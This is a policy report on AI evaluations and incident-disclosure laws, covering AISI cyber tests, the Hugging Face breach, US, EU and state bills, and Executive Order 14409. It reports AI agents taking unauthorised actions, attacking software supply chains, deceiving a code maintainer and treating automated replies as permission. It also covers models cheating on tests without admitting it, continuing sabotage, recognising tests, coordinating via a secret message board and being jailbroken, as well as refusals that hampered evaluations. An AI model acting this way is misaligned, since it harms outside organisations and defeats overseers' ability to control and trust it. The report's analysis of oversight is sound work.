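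AISI measures progress over time by estimating each model's "time horizon", the length of hacking task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The difference is large over a year:

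8-month doubling: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times longer

4.7-month doubling: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times longer

At the first rate, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 after a year, and at the second, to about 94. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The estimate is based on little data. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks were longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also capped each model at 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

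The general direction is better established than the exact rate. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Lyptus Research, a separate group that tested models alongside ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks generally, using data from METR, a research non-profit.

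AISI has also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that success rates had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The tests took place in simplified conditions, and AISI thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed.

### Behaviour that AISI had not planned to measure

In July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them 122 times in all. The models had internet access, and AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive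 its maintainer, who refused the code.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. OpenAI notes that AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. These errors don't explain all of the misbehaviour, because in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

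AISI discovered the behaviour after three days, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Anthropic had already introduced Mythos 5 in June, so this was not a pre-release finding.

AISI then used the incident to design a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar, and ran it before OpenAI launched the model just over five weeks after AISI had raised the alarm. This time other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the supply chain of outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify which parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still carried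 out such attacks occasionally, so unclear instructions can't have been the only cause.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. A company that relied on its agents to ask before doing something risky would have had little protection.

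During the dispute over access, AISI argued that testing some of the leading models lets it follow the whole industry. This is roughly true of hacking ability, but AISI can't safely infer how one model will behave from tests of another. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, from rival companies, had average pass rates of 71.4 and 68.6 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks. In the July runs, however, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved very differently, and even two OpenAI models differed widely in the later simulation.

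### What do success and failure prove?

If a model completes a difficult task without cheating, it can do that task, at least in the conditions of the test. Testers have to check for cheating, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the test to reach the goal. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit this when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A model that finds the answer by exploiting a fault in the test has shown a different ability from the one the testers wanted to measure, and possibly a more worrying one.

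Failures are harder to interpret than successes. The testers may have chosen poor instructions or allowed too little computation, or the model may have failed for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems, but the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computer network that came before them. AISI pointed out that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

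A model that fails every test may still be capable of the task if testers made only a few attempts. A model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time has about a one in 20 chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten failures therefore can't rule out a success rate that an attacker would find very useful.

Refusals also limit what testers can learn. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research. A model that refuses the work has no opportunity to sabotage it, so those runs provide little evidence of whether it would.

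In later tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. AISI also placed models in the middle of a sabotage attempt to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI asked readers to interpret these results cautiously, partly because models were getting better at recognising tests.

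A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or may deliberately underperform to hide an ability. Tests are hard to disguise. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its research platform and took some steps to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

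Recognition could also have distorted the Astra result in either direction. Astra may have attacked more freely because it had noticed that nothing was real, or held back because it suspected a test. AISI considered this the main limitation of the study. OpenAI made a related concession six days after the launch, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

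### From a test score to the laboratory

A model's high score on biology questions can be a poor guide to its practical effect. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent on the AI Security Institute's biology questions, and the best models now do far better. But the institute says that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory.

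Hong and colleagues tested the practical effect directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

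A government that had looked only at the question scores would probably have expected the models to help much more. The trial suggests that they did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the group with language models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Experienced scientists might also get more out of a model than beginners, since they would know what to ask and could recognise a bad answer.

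The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared. Pre-release testers have even less time. The most informative studies of real harm take too long for them, so testers must usually infer the harm from faster tests that measure something else.

The connection between test scores and real-world harm is uncertain in cybersecurity too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That is a fair objection to treating the scores as a forecast of disaster. But it doesn't show that the scores were wrong, because AISI measures what models can do without their usual protections, and developers release them to the public with safeguards.

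### Evidence or certification?

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for statutory powers and gave three main reasons why evaluations were not enough to show that a model was safe. It based these reasons on interviews with dozens of people who worked on evaluations or had experience of safety in other industries.

First, companies can manipulate the results by training models on the test questions or choosing favourable tests. Second, a small change to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so testers who examine one version may learn little about the version that reaches customers. The Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers approve one model and the public gets another. Third, safety depends on how people use a product. Drug regulators know roughly who will take a medicine and for what, but a company can build almost anything on a general-purpose model.

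The Ada Lovelace Institute published its research in full in *Under the radar?* in July 2024. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reports the institute's conclusion that evaluations are useful but insufficient by themselves.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) largely agreed. Its chair had written in its progress report that May that many risks "won't be inherent to the model" but would come from how people deployed it. In October AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to certify with confidence that a system was safe. It saw its results as evidence that could help a developer improve its safeguards and a government prepare.

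Later results support both positions. The two versions of Mythos Preview performed differently within weeks of each other, which fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's second objection. But the results on company networks were still informative about those particular versions, and they did not have to certify the models to be useful.

The Ada Lovelace Institute went too far in claiming that testing is only meaningful when a regulator can block a release, because AISI's warnings can help developers and network owners even if the model goes on sale. But the Institute can consistently doubt evaluations and still want a regulator to have the power to block. Testers can sometimes give a regulator the good evidence of danger it needs to block a model, even though neither the Institute nor AISI believed they could yet provide the good evidence of safety it would need to approve one.

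*Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that even better pre-release tests would come too late to prevent some risks. A dangerous model must exist before anyone can evaluate it, and by then thieves could steal it from the company or staff could release it by accident. The think tank therefore wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too risky to build. Pre-release tests could still help with that decision, because results for one generation of models give some indication of what the next may do.

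### How quickly findings go out of date

AISI's April figures for Mythos Preview were out of date after about a month. By then, AISI had received a newer version of the model under the same name, so outsiders couldn't tell from the name that it had changed. AISI had anticipated this problem in 2024, when it proposed testing models at intervals throughout their lives, for instance after a major update, when a developer adds tools, or when outsiders find a better way to use the model. Each extra round of testing uses staff who could be evaluating newer models.

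Testing a closed model also indicates what models that anyone can download may soon be able to do. In July 2026 AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap persisted, open models would match the Mythos Preview of April 2026 between August and November. A government that learned in April what Mythos Preview could do therefore had perhaps half a year to prepare before people could run something similar without the developer's safeguards.

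AISI's own tests also become too easy for newer models. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. After that result, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

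## What did reports and pre-release tests miss, and do disclosure laws fill the gap?

Pre-release testing works best when a model poses no danger until its public release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during training, testing or internal use. A check shortly before release doesn't cover any of these stages. In the best-documented case, OpenAI had never meant to release the main model involved.

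### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

On the weekend of 11 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

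OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day, but only to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened next. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on Artifactory, a software repository, linked it to its own hacking tests and began revoking credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this publicly the next day.

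For four days, Hugging Face and law enforcement knew about the break-in but not who had done it, and OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. A reporting duty on OpenAI would not have closed this gap, because the company hadn't yet noticed what its agents had done.

Pre-release testing would probably not have closed the gap either. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but that a research model used by only a small number of OpenAI staff was mainly responsible. OpenAI was not about to release that model, so no pre-release check was due. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Testers who examined OpenAI's public products would therefore have seen better protection than the company had on its research systems.

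Independent scrutiny came later and covered only part of the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that on 24 July neither company had given the exact date of the attack. On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the following week, when OpenAI failed to recognise it. OpenAI (2026) had also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check its understanding of what the models did on both companies' networks. People outside OpenAI therefore have better evidence about how the agents behaved than about why the company took so long to notice.

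### Slower discoveries

OpenAI took longer to report another case. In June its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it. A legal deadline could have shortened the delay after OpenAI knew, but only better monitoring could have shortened the time it took to find out.

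On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). That month AISI was publishing results on another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, but access to a model doesn't let outside testers see what happens in the developer's own test environment. AISI also had trouble controlling agents under test that July.

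Meanwhile, the US government was designing another pre-release check. In June, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework for government access to models up to 30 days before release (Executive Order 14409). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. A review tied to a release date would miss models that developers never release.

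To prevent a repeat of these incidents, a government would need to know how companies isolate and monitor the systems they test. Disclosure laws cover some of this, but they mainly require companies to report incidents to officials afterwards.

### What the European Union can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the "systemic risk" threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn that a model exists while the company is still training it. The Act also requires developers of these models to test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

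The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and has issued its first binding requests. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to provide access. It can fine a company for breaking the underlying duties, supplying misleading information or refusing access, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let the Commission check what a developer says, which the US government did not plan to do when it drafted its 2024 reporting rule.

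But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face is probably excluded. GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to bring under the Act because OpenAI sells it. The Commission therefore has strong verification powers, but mainly over models that a company sells or intends to sell.

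### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what happens inside a company. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

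Two kinds of report go to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Any developer above the compute threshold must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- A larger developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself.

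The second duty addresses the gap that the 2026 incidents exposed, because it covers models that the public may never use. Officials could have learned from it that a developer was running persistent, cooperating agents on its own systems. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, so whether officials would have learned this depends on what the company considered a catastrophic risk.

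The duty to report incidents would have been less useful in July because of how the law defines an incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the damage has to be enormous. No account of the Hugging Face breach mentions deaths, injuries or damage on that scale. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had used a secret message board, so officials could have argued that this definition applied, and OpenAI could have argued that the risk fell short of a catastrophe. California's law was in force at the time, but it is unclear whether it required a report.

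Nobody routinely verifies what companies send to the Office of Emergency Services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the state's best check on a misleading summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of these incidents. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

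Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, in which an auditor can compare a company's published safety plan with what the company does, for example by asking to see the logs of a test environment. Audits can check the company's own account and provide some evidence on the third of the four questions, how a model behaves in use. They are less useful for finding out what a model can do, because that requires testing the model itself.

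### The FRONTIER Act

On 25 June, before the news from Hugging Face, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs.

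Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A press release from the Office of Rep. Trahan included a statement calling the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

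| Tier | Condition, with money counted over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report incidents; publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety plan; register; pay for a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
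| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Pay a licensed outside body to assess its safety continually, with a report at least every six months |

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, which also notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no actual harm. Losing control of a model would count as an incident by itself, so the Hugging Face breach would very probably have qualified.

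Even so, the bill would not have made OpenAI disclose the incident any sooner. OpenAI had the necessary facts on 19 or 20 July, so its report would have been due on 22 or 23 July, and it disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. The deadline would have mattered more in the Medicare case, if that counted as an incident, because OpenAI took at least ten days to report it after finding out, and the bill would have allowed three.

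A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also favours companies that monitor their systems badly, since they learn of fewer incidents. The bill partly addresses this by requiring large developers' safety plans to explain how they identify incidents, and by letting the Under Secretary set minimum standards for the plans. Auditors would then check whether companies follow them.

The bill would also let members of the public report incidents. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report but could choose whether to review one from the public. In July, Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, knew about it well before the developer did. If the law had been in force, officials could have chosen not to review Hugging Face's report.

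The FRONTIER Act's proposed registry would also leave a gap, because it would list large developers and their addresses and owners, but not the models they are training. The 2023 executive order required developers to report current and planned training runs, and nothing in the Act's registration duty replaces that requirement.

The tiers also leave a gap for laboratories with little revenue. The higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells nothing would stay in the lowest one. It would have to report incidents but not the risks from using its models internally, even if it had no product and used them only internally.

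The bill does more than existing American laws to get information checked. The bodies that assess very large developers would see unredacted records and send their reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. But the bill's wording needs work. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the yearly audit report, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

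The table compares the bill with the laws passed in Europe, California and New York on the four questions about a model: what exists, what it can do, how it behaves in use and what harm follows.

| Law | Questions it helps to answer | Who receives the information | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | What exists; what it can do; how it behaves in use, through incident reports | The European Commission | The Commission, which can demand documents and test models |
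| California's SB 53 | What it can do; how it behaves in use, including inside the company | The Office of Emergency Services; the public gets safety plans and model reports | Nobody routinely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California's, with faster incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | That office oversees developers |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | What it can do; how it behaves in use, including inside the company | An Under Secretary of Commerce; states' attorneys general if they opt in; the public gets redacted versions | Auditors and, for the largest developers, licensed assessors |

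None of them answers the fourth question well. An incident report may describe harm a developer knows its model caused, but a criminal who uses the model successfully has no reason to tell the developer. To find out whether attacks are becoming more common, a government also needs reports from victims and a way to tell which attacks involved AI.

### Federal proposals in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act was still awaiting a committee vote in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote the bill, had begun to disagree. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would widen incident reporting and let states keep stricter laws. Obernolte had not signed on to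 the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improved the prospects for Trahan's version. They will still face a Republican president, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Its main requirements, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), are that developers test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the most serious kind. On disclosure, the draft is close to the FRONTIER Act, which eases the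 suspicion a company invites by drafting rules for itself. The policy framework behind the draft is stricter in one respect, because it covers developers of very large models if either their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory with no sales would still be covered if it spent enough on research.

The two proposals differ more over who could suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary do it by emergency order, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to ask a federal judge to do it.

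In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a disclosure measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and dangerous cyber capabilities.

Some newer proposals cover the use of AI to build AI. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Cantwell's framework would require reports when such self-improvement becomes unsafe.

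This information would be new to governments. A company whose models did much of its research could progress faster without releasing anything, and neither a pre-release test nor a report on a finished model would show why. But the share of research that AI performs is hard to define. A company might get very different answers depending on whether it counted lines of code, hours of work or important decisions, so officials would need a common measure to compare companies or follow a trend.

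### Is the burden too great?

Industry mainly objects to the number of different laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued in December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

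The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and states passed 131 of those in 2025. It is of very little use for judging what incident reports would cost a few developers with enormous training budgets. Small businesses that only use AI would not have to file any reports under the FRONTIER Act. Companies that do have to file might worry more about the penalties than the paperwork. Each day of delay counts as a separate violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million, so a report filed 30 days late could cost up to $30 million.

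Schruers's argument about duplication is better. A developer could owe reports on a single incident to Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington, with different definitions and deadlines. The original FRONTIER Act would have solved the American part of this problem by barring states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the bill targeted. Trahan's new version would leave stricter state laws in place, so companies would still face several sets of rules.

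People who want to keep the state laws have two good replies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke alongside Fiefia and Schruers, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

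The other reply is that state laws should stay in place until their federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the FRONTIER Act, asked Congress for this in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Under the bill, large developers would not need a safety plan or an audit until at least a year after it became law. If the state laws lapsed at once, officials could know less during that year than they do now. A single federal form that every state accepted would remove much of the duplication without this risk.

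### How much should stay secret?

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information from the public, because a detailed account of a security failure can help the next attacker. The FRONTIER Act would let them remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explained why. Incident reports would be confidential, and only officials who needed the information could read them. Congress and the president would get a yearly summary without names, starting by January 2028.

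De Mooy thinks governments can publish their rules while keeping their assessment methods secret. Under export controls, officials have long published the encryption strength or computing performance that brings a product under the rules, and kept their assessment methods classified. A government could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review of a model and keep its test questions secret.

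The Hugging Face breach gives another reason to make reports public. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the same day. A confidential report to an agency would have reached OpenAI only if an official had passed it on, and that official would have had to guess which developer to call. An agency that receives confidential reports should therefore be able to send all the large developers a quick, anonymous warning asking them to check their own systems, since a yearly summary would come far too late.

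### Where should the threshold be?

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) argues that a threshold set too low burdens harmless models and one set too high misses dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act fixes one fault in the 2024 reporting rule by adding up the computation from every stage of training, so a developer could no longer stay under 10²⁶ operations by calling its later training a separate run.

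However, the bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Its drafters seem to have expected that ordinary models would grow past 10²⁶ operations and that the law would then cover too many companies. But developers may also learn to build more capable models with less training compute. A dangerous model could then fall below the threshold, and officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it. Moran's bill is more flexible because it lets the Commerce Department decide which models to cover.

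The right threshold also depends on the duty. An audit costs money every year whether or not anything goes wrong, so there is a good case for limiting audits to the largest developers. A duty to report incidents costs a company very little until an incident happens, so a threshold that is too low would do little harm. Legislators could apply the reporting duty to any developer whose agents break into someone else's computers, regardless of how much computation went into training the agents.

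## Did what governments learned change what they did?

In the worked example, q was the chance that a government imposes a rule after a test raises an alarm. At q = 0, even a perfect test was worth nothing, because the government never acted on the result. The clearest evidence about q comes from 2026. In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find obscure software flaws and work out how to exploit them. By mid-June, President Trump had ordered a new testing process for such models, and his administration had forced two newer Anthropic models offline.

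### From required tests to a voluntary order

Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies and organisations to look for vulnerabilities, and said the model had found thousands (SiliconANGLE, 2026). AISI's tests that month supported the claim that the model was a capable attacker, at least against weakly defended networks.

In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director met once with technology and cybersecurity companies and once with trade groups about the security concerns that such models raised. It was also discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The White House was reportedly considering a broader order that would require developers to get approval before deploying a new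 model. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

Trump postponed the order and then signed it on 2 June. By then review was voluntary, and the government had up to 30 days with each model. An earlier draft had allowed 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Under AISI's plan, testing a model that raised concerns in the first two rounds would take at least five weeks. American testers may work faster because the order concerns only cyber capabilities, but 30 days is still short for the models that most need attention.

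### What Executive Order 14409 does

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three bodies 60 days to set up a testing system. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The system has two parts:

- a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests that measure a model's cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the director of the NSA designates it a "covered frontier model";
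- a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose which "trusted partners" get it early.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to those other partners, who may receive it well before the public does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, so under the order officials could have begun testing it in March. This timing is sensible, because a window tied to the public launch might have opened only after dozens of outsiders had the model.

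The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Designation by the NSA's director places no restriction on a model's developer, who may decline to share the model and may release it on schedule. If acting means imposing a binding limit, q is zero under this part of the order.

Most of the order's firm instructions concern defence. Within 30 days, officials had to prioritise protecting military and national security systems and issue binding directives on the security of civilian ones. They also had to form a clearinghouse, which companies could choose to join, to find and check software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The White House later launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate cyber defence that uses AI.

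Repairing software is a reasonable response to a finding that models have become good at hacking. It protects users against any attacker, including one running a foreign or open-weight model that an American licensing rule would not reach. In the worked example, harmful models cause a loss of 100 without a rule. If better defences cut that loss to 60, the expected loss without a rule falls from 20 to 12, and no developer has to withhold anything.

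It is unclear whether the agencies could do the work. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, describes CISA as "in tatters", because the administration had removed a third of its workforce and pushed almost every top career official to leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order came with no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The briefing also says the voluntary review could fail if major developers don't take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks.

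### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a much stronger step without relying on that order. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model for the general public with extra safeguards, and the more capable Mythos 5. On 12 June it received a directive suspending access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

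The legal basis was export control, the law that lets the government restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of these powers to regulate a frontier model in this way. The order's bar on licensing did not prevent this, because it only stops officials from reading a licensing power into the order's own section on frontier models and leaves powers from other laws in place. In 2024, Anderljung and Korinek had thought it unclear whether the government had any power to intervene after an alarming report, but it turned out that an export-control order aimed at foreigners could cut off everyone's access to a model.

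The evidence is harder to judge, because the fullest public account comes from Anthropic, the company that was ordered to suspend access to its model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that somebody had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said that the method had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

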